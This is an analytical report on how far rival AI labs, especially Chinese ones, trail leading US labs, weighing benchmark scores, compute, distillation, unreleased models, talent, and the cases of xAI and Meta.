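Kimi K3's lag depends on how it is measured. On the index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, scaling01 calculated an observed lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. It also came first, ahead of every American model, in a ranking of web page designs based on people's preferences, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, it scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%.

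Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. In one test, ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

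The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

A score less than half as high does not necessarily mean a very long lag, because in the steep middle part of the S-shaped curve, a modest difference in capability produces a large difference in score. The leaders had also jumped ahead only recently. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest ever increases in cyber capability, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire of that American think tank interpreted the joint results as a lag of about six months. His figure is uncertain, because the two institutes could run only some of their usual tests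 and based their overall cyber estimate on ExploitBench alone.

McGuire thought that China was staying six to eight months behind overall. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, thought that Kimi K3 had disproved this, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Their disagreement over the same model is about as large as the difference between the tests.

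More organisations tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, so its results show more clearly how much estimates of the lag vary. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it level with a model from December 2025 overall and with one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a longer lag on long simulated attacks than on short tasks that each test a particular skill. Z.ai's own comparison was the most favourable to the model.

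| Test of GLM-5.2 | American models at a similar level | Observed lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, as reported by Z.ai | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 0.6 to 2 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks combined (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All benchmarks combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
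| Epoch Capabilities Index, calculated from Epoch AI | Between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 7 to 8 months |

CAISI's results on individual tests show where the differences come from. On advanced high school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95.0%, which mostly means that the test was too easy for both. On PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. CAISI had kept this test private, so no developer could have trained on it. Epoch also warns that makers of open-weight models seem to optimise harder for public benchmarks, which would make their measured lag too short. An estimate of the lag in general ability should therefore give more weight to hard, private tests than to a developer's selection of public ones.

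The lag in cyber ability seems to be shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025, and four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026. But a lag measured in one field is a poor guide to the lag in another. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks and about eight months behind in CAISI's overall measure, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.

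News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is even harder to interpret. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the leading American model 2.7% ahead of its closest Chinese competitor in March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The American model had 1,503 points on a leaderboard, so its lead was about 40 points. These points are like chess ratings, but are based on people choosing between two models' answers. A 40-point lead means that people are expected to prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage gap depends on where the scale starts, so subtracting 1,000 from every rating would raise it to 8% without changing how often people are expected to prefer the leader's answer.

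Epoch's index has the same problem. Kimi K3 trails the leader by five points, or 3%, which amounts to four or five months. A reader can't tell whether 3% represents two weeks or a year without knowing how fast the leader's score has been rising.

Percentages from different organisations can't form a trend either. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of 9% for May 2026 and 6% for June. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3% and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure from seven months earlier was lower. Stanford's gap had widened from 0.4% in February 2025, yet the press presented its report as evidence of near-parity.

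### Models that labs have not released

All these lags use release dates, but a lab has a model before the public does. If the leader holds its models back for longer than the rival does, the published lag is too short:

true lag = observed lag + leader's holding time − rival's holding time

Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Counting from that date would lengthen scaling01's forward estimates from 8.6 and 11 months to about 10 and 12.4 months. scaling01 also thinks that American labs test for safety more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add about a month to the lag. If a lab held a model for seven months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and its rival released its own models immediately, a five-month lag would grow to twelve months.

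The bias may have grown during 2026. scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 most likely appeared to catch up because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models, given the legal uncertainty over releasing models with dangerous cyber and weapons-related abilities. Nobody outside the labs can convert the difference into months without benchmark scores for the unreleased models. If the companies stopped releasing their best models, Chinese developers would eventually match the newest public ones and the published lag would fall towards zero, even if the real gap was widening. A thief inside one of these labs would probably be after the recipe for the internal model, and a lag based on public models is a poor guide to how long that recipe would take to reproduce.

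## Separating skill from compute, data and talent

From 2023 to 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average, and their developers had far fewer chips. To estimate how much of that lag might come from missing skill, an analyst can subtract the lag that an equally skilled rival with the same chip shortage would have had. The analyst then has to correct the remainder for distillation, which makes a rival look closer than it is, and for differences in data, experiments and staff. With current figures, the subtraction alone leaves anything from minus five months to plus five, so observed lags neither establish a delay from missing skill nor rule one out.

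### The lag that compute alone predicts

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use it. If a new method lets a lab reach the same capability with half the computing power, the lab's effective compute doubles without any new chips.

Suppose a rival uses the same methods as the leader but has a tenth of the computing. Its effective compute today is what the leader had when the leader's was ten times smaller. To find how long ago that was, the analyst can reuse the formula for Liang's efficiency gap, with growth in chips now included:

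expected lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

If computing grows fivefold a year and better methods add a factor of three, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The expected lag in years for a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing is then the natural logarithm of 10 divided by that of 15, which is 0.85, or about 10 months. At 30-fold growth, the lag falls to about eight months. A rival with a third of the leader's computing would be about five months behind at 15-fold growth.

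If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the observed seven-month lag amounts to a 4.8-fold gap in effective compute. If the rival has a third of the leader's computing, that deficit explains all but two months of the lag, and the rival's methods must be about 1.6 times less efficient than the leader's. If it has a tenth, it is three months closer than expected from its chips, and its methods must be twice as efficient as the leader's. That is possible, but distillation is a likelier explanation.

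Newer growth rates change these figures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that computing for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The growth from better methods is much less certain. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collects central estimates from threefold to about twentyfold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from two to 50. Multiplied by the fivefold growth in computing, that guess gives combined growth of 50-fold a year.

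| Yearly growth of effective compute | Expected lag, threefold deficit | Expected lag, tenfold deficit | What is left of a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (5 × 2, low end of Ho's interval) | 5.7 months | 12.0 months | −5.0 to +1.3 months |
| 15-fold (5 × 3) | 4.9 months | 10.2 months | −3.2 to +2.1 months |
| 30-fold (5 × 6) | 3.9 months | 8.1 months | −1.1 to +3.1 months |
| 50-fold (5 × 10, Ho's best guess) | 3.4 months | 7.1 months | −0.1 to +3.6 months |
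| 250-fold (5 × 50, high end of Ho's interval) | 2.4 months | 5.0 months | +2.0 to +4.6 months |

At Ho's best guess, a tenfold deficit accounts for the whole lag and a threefold deficit for about half of it.

Growth has probably been faster still in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to three times. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. If the leader makes the same gains in half the time, every expected lag in the table halves, and a tenfold deficit explains only about three and a half months at Ho's best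 guess.

The seven-month average covers a period ending in December 2025, so it should be compared with the slower rates of progress, and the faster rates should be used only for a lag measured now. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber ability in October 2026. If progress has doubled in speed, even a tenfold deficit would leave about three months of that lag unexplained.

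### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula assumes that the rival learned of every new method on the same day as the leader. The remainder therefore includes any delay caused by secrets the leader has kept. A thief with the recipe would have those secrets, so the delay due to unwritten skill alone could be much shorter than the remainder.

Using these growth rates to look for a skill gap between labs is also partly circular, because in one of the papers behind them, Ho and colleagues assumed that every lab had equally good methods at any given time. Ho now calls that assumption clearly false, and reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that it could have made the estimated rate as much as nine times too high.

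The compute ratio is also ambiguous, because it can compare companies' total spending on computing or the amount used to train single models. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), but that spending includes the chips that serve customers. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, and speculatively guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. The two ratios are similar here, but they may not be for another pair of companies. The relevant ratio for this report covers training and research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes new estimates of how five of the largest developers divide their computing between research, training and serving customers, which should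 make that ratio easier to calculate.

Many better methods help more in larger runs, so treating them as equally helpful at every scale is a further simplification. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one design improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Ho describes a real experiment that found the same pattern. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These were tiny runs, and nobody has repeated the comparison near the scale of a frontier model. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly observes that DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at scale.

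A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing can therefore be more than tenfold behind in effective computing. If a method multiplies efficiency by four at the leader's scale but only three at the rival's, the gap grows from tenfold to 13-fold. At 50-fold growth, this lengthens the expected lag from 7.1 months to 7.9. Some of the rival's apparent weakness in engineering may come from using the same methods in smaller runs.

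### Anthropic's December 2026 figures

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models back to 2023, which gave outsiders a way to test these inputs (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026, in Chinese) reports Kaplan's view that better algorithms account for most of the recent gains in capability, so the total computing used to train a model is a poor guide to how good it is. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders tend to overestimate the computing behind Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer.

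Both statements reduce how much of the lag compute can explain. If outsiders overestimate the leader's computing, they also overestimate the rival's deficit. At 50-fold growth, correcting a tenfold deficit to a threefold one raises the unexplained part of a seven-month lag from zero to 3.6 months. Faster progress in methods also increases the unexplained part, because it raises the growth rate. On Kaplan's evidence, secrets, data and skill could therefore explain more of the lag.

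It is unclear how large the correction should be. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring chips. Vladimir Nesov, who forecasts AI hardware, replied with a halved estimate of the hardware behind some of Anthropic's Opus models. But Nesov also pointed out that the disclosure was about "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10^26 operations. Those models set the frontier, so they matter most for the lag. The leader's training compute also doesn't always rise from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

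Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it wants regulators to lower the computing threshold in AI laws to 10^25 operations, and the case for doing so is stronger if capable models need little computing. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information would weaken Anthropic's competitive position somewhat, and the lower threshold might burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their figures.

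Kaplan's data also show how much capability comes from work after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference. Published estimates of progress in methods mostly leave it out because developers reveal little about how much compute they use for it. The growth rate in the formula is therefore least reliable for reinforcement learning, even though that kind of training has recently mattered most.

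The observed lag may also need the earlier correction for unreleased models. An internal Anthropic model dated September 2026 scored 181.8 on the company's index, while its best public model in November, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Anthropic was therefore at least two months ahead of its own releases. If a rival released its models immediately, a published lag of seven months would mean an actual lag of about nine.

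Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. But a lab can need far more chips to discover a method than to use it once. A shortage of chips may therefore explain much of the time a thief would have needed to rediscover a method, but only a little of the time it takes to absorb a stolen one.

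### How distillation hides a gap in skill

In the strict sense, distillation means training a model on a stronger model's probabilities for every possible next token, but people now also use the word for training on the stronger model's finished answers. Either way, a rival gains capability without learning how the leader produced it.

DeepSeek has shown how well distillation can work. It used about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly four billion tokens, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 scored 97.3%, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same three models scored 71.5%, 62.1% and 33.8%. Epoch calculates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA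 and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH.

The difference between the two tests is a reason for caution, because a rival can distil a narrow skill with very little compute and will seem to have caught up if the benchmark tests that skill. There is less evidence on broader ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. People preferred GPT-5 to its mini version only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Ho concludes from this evidence that distillation might give severalfold savings across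 a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and alleges that MiniMax had at least ten million exchanges with it. At around 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this was enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. But the figure is only alleged, and the amount of data doesn't show how much a model gained from it. Some analysts look for distillation by checking which words a model overuses. Their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's, but Ho has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's data, so this evidence is hard to interpret.

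The formula can convert a guess about the gain from distillation into months of lag. Suppose a rival has a tenfold compute deficit, an observed lag of seven months and a threefold gain from distillation. At 50-fold annual growth, a factor of three is worth 3.4 months, so the rival would have been about 10.4 months behind without distillation. Compute accounts for 7.1 of those months, leaving 3.3 for everything else. An analyst who ignored distillation would have found a remainder of about zero and concluded that the rival was as skilled as the leader.

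Distillation works less well as the rival's model gets smaller, and the leader can withhold its best models or sell them only to selected customers. It also doesn't fully replace reinforcement learning. A model that can reason across many kinds of task typically needs to learn from its own trial and error, so its developers have to build the tasks, the grading and the software to run them. Anthropic uses thousands of these task environments, according to 机器之心, and heavy training on even one with a badly designed reward can amplify bad behaviour. A rival can copy the finished model's answers without seeing the environments or learning how Anthropic's engineers found the faulty ones. It would discover what it was missing when it tried to improve the model further or run a stolen recipe.

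### Data, experiments and staff

Better data can be mistaken for better skill, since both let a lab do more with the same chips. Ho thinks data accounts for much of the progress usually credited to algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If training efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's training would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. Meanwhile, developers have replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered and often machine-written text. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning.

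A rival can buy some training data. Surge AI, which supplies it, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. The value of data that a rival can't buy is harder to judge. It depends on whether the rival can get much the same benefit by distillation, which Taboga (2026) treats as unresolved in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

The same formula can convert any estimate of a data gap into time. At 50-fold annual growth, the factor of two that Liang attributed to data is worth about two months, and so is the factor of two for model structure and training. The total of about four months is shorter than the 12 calculated earlier because this growth rate includes added chips and assumes faster progress in methods. Only the two months for structure and training could include tacit skill, and secrets account for some of that time.

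AI labs use most of the computing they buy for experiments rather than for the final training of a model, and Epoch finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI do too. If those companies could learn everything they needed from the leaders' papers and former employees, they would presumably run fewer experiments. Taboga points out that DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for training the base model behind R1 leaves out earlier research and tests. A shortage of chips for experiments slows a rival's discoveries, which lengthens its observed lag. It should delay a thief much less, because the recipe already contains the results of the leader's experiments. This is another reason to expect the absorption time to be shorter than the lag.

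Talent is the hardest cause to remove. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho estimates that the American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living, and thinks the richest labs probably have the best people. But pay is weak evidence of ability, since DeepSeek's inexperienced and less well-paid team invented methods that other labs went on to study. Talent is also different from tacit skill, because a brilliant engineer who has never trained a large model still lacks that skill. Nobody has a reliable factor for either to put into the formula, so the remainder includes both.

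### Whether copying can make up for a compute gap

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho argues that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing probably could not keep up with them by copying their methods. Economists have found that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2% to 3%. That benefit seems far too small to offset a tenfold disadvantage. The richest labs also learn from their competitors by reading their papers and hiring their researchers, and if both sides gain equally, the gap stays the same.

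Copying also takes time, because even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need a new training run to use it. Ho supposes that this takes three months, during which the leader moves further ahead. The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, although Epoch AI sees economic reasons to limit them to about nine months.

The best evidence that copying can be quick comes from AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team produced a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design, but not the exact architecture or training details, which DeepMind published the same day RoseTTAFold appeared. RoseTTAFold was less accurate, averaging about 80% on the proteins from a 2020 competition against AlphaFold 2's 90%, but it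 used about half as much compute.

Since the team had no recipe, it took those seven months to rediscover how to reach the accuracy it did. Any delay from missing only the unwritten skill must have been shorter for that level of accuracy. But the case doesn't transfer easily to language models. The team trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 chips, and a run that small can be repeated until it works. A run of 10^26 operations is more than 30,000 times as large as AlphaFold 2's.

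Ho's argument is about ordinary copying, and theft differs from it in two ways. A thief gets the whole method at once instead of fragments, and the victim learns nothing in return. How much computing a stolen recipe replaces depends on how out of date the thief's own methods were:

compute advantage replaced = (yearly growth from methods)^(years behind in methods)

If methods improve tenfold a year and the thief was seven months behind, the stolen recipe is equivalent to having 3.8 times as much compute. The thief would have to have been a full year behind for the recipe to offset a tenfold compute gap. If methods improve only threefold a year, seven months is equivalent to 1.9 times as much compute. At 50-fold, the top of Ho's interval, it is equivalent to 9.8 times as much, which would almost close the gap. Ho's conclusion therefore holds for theft at his central estimate, but not at every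 rate he considers plausible. Even if the recipe closes the gap, it does so only temporarily, because the leader keeps finding new methods and still has ten times the chips.

Another objection to Ho's argument is that "keeping up" is a matter of degree. By the formula, a tenfold deficit puts a rival about seven months behind at 50-fold growth, and the lag stays at seven months as long as the deficit stays tenfold. Ho similarly suggests that the capability gap has been fairly steady because the compute gap has been. A rival in that position never leads, but it isn't hopelessly behind. Kimi K3, released three months after Ho's essay, ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index.

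A thief that wants to repeat a particular run has to do a fixed amount of computing, so the number of chips it has determines how long the run takes. The formula instead describes a rival that trains whatever its chips allow. If the leader's run took three months and the thief has a third as many chips for it, the thief's run takes nine months, which is about as long as Epoch thinks worthwhile. With a tenth as many, it would take two and a half years, and the thief would do better to train a smaller model. These fractions are of the chips the leader used for that run, not of all the chips it owns, so a rival that puts all its chips into one run may match a leader that divides its chips among experiments, customers and several models.

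The training run should also be subtracted only once. A slow run caused by too few chips is already part of the compute explanation, so subtracting the formula's seven months and then another three for training would make the remainder too small. Not every improvement requires a full run, either. Ho repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement, presumably by training an existing model further.

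### Skill and compute as partial substitutes

Skill and compute can each partly make up for a lack of the other, but all these subtractions treat them as separate causes. An experienced team wastes fewer runs, so it needs fewer chips. A less experienced team can use extra chips to try several settings at once and keep whichever works. Cottier found the same trade-off for GPT-3, where a larger computing budget reduced the experience a team needed.

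Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this relationship, due to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

One researcher chose the exponents rather than measuring them, but they help show what happens when a rival is short of both compute and experience. If the leader makes a certain amount of progress in ten weeks, a rival with a tenth of the research compute and equally good staff would take 28. To match the leader's ten weeks, it would need 6.6 times as much labour. If inexperience halved the useful work a team can do, a rival with the leader's full compute would take about 15 weeks, and one with a tenth of that compute would take 41.

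The compute shortage alone adds 18 weeks and inexperience alone adds five, a total of 23. But the rival with both handicaps is 31 weeks slower than the leader. The other eight weeks come from the combination, because each mistake takes longer to correct when chips are scarce. No analysis can attribute those eight weeks to either cause alone, however good the data.

The same problem affects attempts to explain progress within a single company. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI doing more of the work. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have bought more research compute to keep its faster researchers supplied, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. Outsiders can't easily tell which estimate is right because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic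 removed most of the evidence METR found most informative to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The tacit delay includes the shared weeks because it compares the rival with an experienced team that has the same chips. In this example, that team takes 28 weeks and the rival takes 41, so inexperience adds 13 weeks. It would add only five for a rival with the leader's compute. An estimate of the delay therefore applies only to a particular supply of chips, and one from a well-supplied American lab would be too low for an equally inexperienced Chinese lab with fewer chips.

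## Rivals that had the compute and still trailed

Two American companies, xAI and Meta, have at times had as much computing power for training as the leading labs and still produced weaker models. They are the closest real examples of a well-resourced rival, because a shortage of chips explains less of their lag than it does for Chinese developers. But neither had a leader's code or notes, so each had to work out methods that a rival who stole those files could copy. Both also hired people from leading labs, who brought skill that such a rival would lack.

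Amazon and Microsoft also own huge numbers of chips, but they make poor test cases because neither needed to build a leading model of its own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Amazon rents chips to Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, and how Microsoft has had a similar arrangement with OpenAI.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in July 2023, according to Fortune (2024), or in March, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*. The founding team of 12 came largely from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to Intelligibberish's *xAI 'Wasn't Built Right'* (2026), so the company had experienced people from the start.

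Around the beginning of September 2024, xAI switched on Colossus, a data centre in Tennessee with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Musk said it took 122 days to build. In February 2025, the company released Grok 3, the first model in Epoch AI's data to take more than 10^26 operations to train. If Grok 3 counts as xAI's first model near the frontier, the company got there 19 to 23 months after its founding, but less than six months after Colossus came online.

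The team had already trained Grok 2, but Grok 3's run was about 15 times as large. The training run and most of any delay from inexperience at the new scale had to fit into those six months. This is good evidence that a team with some experience can move up to a much larger scale quickly.

xAI's extra chips may have hidden a gap in methods, however. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, about 14 times the 3.4 × 10^25 used for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from about the same time. If the two models were equally capable, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, xAI's methods were about 14 months behind Anthropic's. The Claude figure could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, which would put the lag between eight and 19 months. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, says only that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably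 inefficient for their size. Secrets and data, rather than unwritten skill, would account for part of any such gap.

One leaked figure measures engineering skill more directly. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* describes an internal memo that put xAI's model FLOPs utilisation at about 11%. Model FLOPs utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical computing power that a developer manages to use for its models. A researcher at another company called xAI's figure appallingly low, but said most of its competitors struggled to pass 40%.

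xAI had around 500,000 chips. At 11% utilisation, they did as much useful work as about 140,000 chips would at 40%. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, losing a factor of 3.6 costs about four months. If the competitors manage only 30%, it costs about three.

Missing skill explains only part of that loss. The figure covered a few weeks, and chips can sit partly idle while researchers study results and decide what to run next. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* also cites the mix of chip types in the original cluster as a cause, which better engineers could have worked around but not removed. A thief would also get the leader's tools for keeping chips busy.

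In March 2026, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that the company was rebuilding from the foundations. By then, nine of the other 11 co-founders had left, Fortune (2026) reported. The Next Web reported that this was at least the second time Musk had announced such a rebuild. Experienced people take their skill with them when they leave, and from outside, the resulting delay looks much like that of a company that never had the skill. But the cause is management, and a rival with a stable team might avoid it.

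xAI was also no longer especially rich in chips. At the end of 2025, it was using computing equivalent to about 615,000 H100s, compared with 1.19 million for Anthropic and 1.74 million for OpenAI, by Epoch AI's median estimates. At 50-fold growth, that deficit alone would put xAI two to three months behind. Yet in May 2026 it agreed to lease the whole of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 chips, to Anthropic, keeping the newer Colossus 2 for itself (Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) describes the deal). In June it agreed to rent about 110,000 more to Google, as measuredai, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, reports. The rent may have been worth more to the company than faster research, but a lab held back mainly by a shortage of chips would be unlikely to rent so many to its competitors.

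Musk's own remarks give a rough record of xAI's position during 2026:

- In March, he admitted that Grok was behind in coding and aimed to catch up by the middle of the year, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*.
- On 8 July, xAI released Grok 4.5, which he said came close to Claude Opus 4.8, then about six weeks old (钛媒体's *Grok 4.5和Claude 4.8，在我电脑里“打”起来了*, in Chinese).
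- The same week, he called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI" and said that no company had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable (ChinaTechNews.com's *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026)).
- In September, he rated Grok 4.7 about level with Claude Opus 5.0 and thought that Grok 4.9 might match Fable (凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), in Chinese).
- On 10 November, he said that Grok 4.8, which xAI had still not released, was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5 (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026)).

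Anthropic first released Fable 5 in June. If Musk meant that version in September, then by his ranking xAI had still not released a match for it more than four months later. But Grok 4.6 had already beaten Fable 5 in August on Artificial Analysis's index of agent tasks, where it tied for first place with Claude Opus 5 (24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026)). xAI's observed lag in the second half of 2026 was therefore between zero, by that index, and more than four months, by Musk's general impression. Musk has a reason to make Grok sound good, so his admissions that it trails are more credible than his claims that it is close.

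### Meta

Meta's difficulties are harder to blame on inexperience. It had already copied GPT-3 and trained Llama 3, whose largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, more than GPT-4. But its next family of models, Llama 4, was "widely panned as a dud" when it came out in April 2025 (Fortune, 2026). According to *Life After Llama*, critics alleged that answers to benchmark questions had got into its training data.

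In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its own chief AI officer. It then recruited researchers for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with pay packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars. The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the company spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, including model design and choice of data.

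The rebuild worked. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52 points on the firm's main index, behind only Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 at its release, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement in Meta's underlying methods because Muse Spark, unlike Maverick, reasons before answering.

Meta was therefore near the frontier ten months after its restart. It was still at least two months behind on the index, since Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview the day before. Muse Spark was weaker at practical work, scoring 1,427 on a test of realistic office tasks, compared with 1,676 for GPT-5.4. In July, Meta released an update, Muse Spark 1.1, which it claimed beat Google's latest Gemini on coding and reasoning benchmarks (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model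 Muse Spark*).

Compute explains little of this lag. At the end of 2025, Meta Superintelligence Labs was using the equivalent of about a million H100s, not far below Anthropic's total. Epoch AI's interval for Meta's figure is wide, from 606,000 to 1.64 million.

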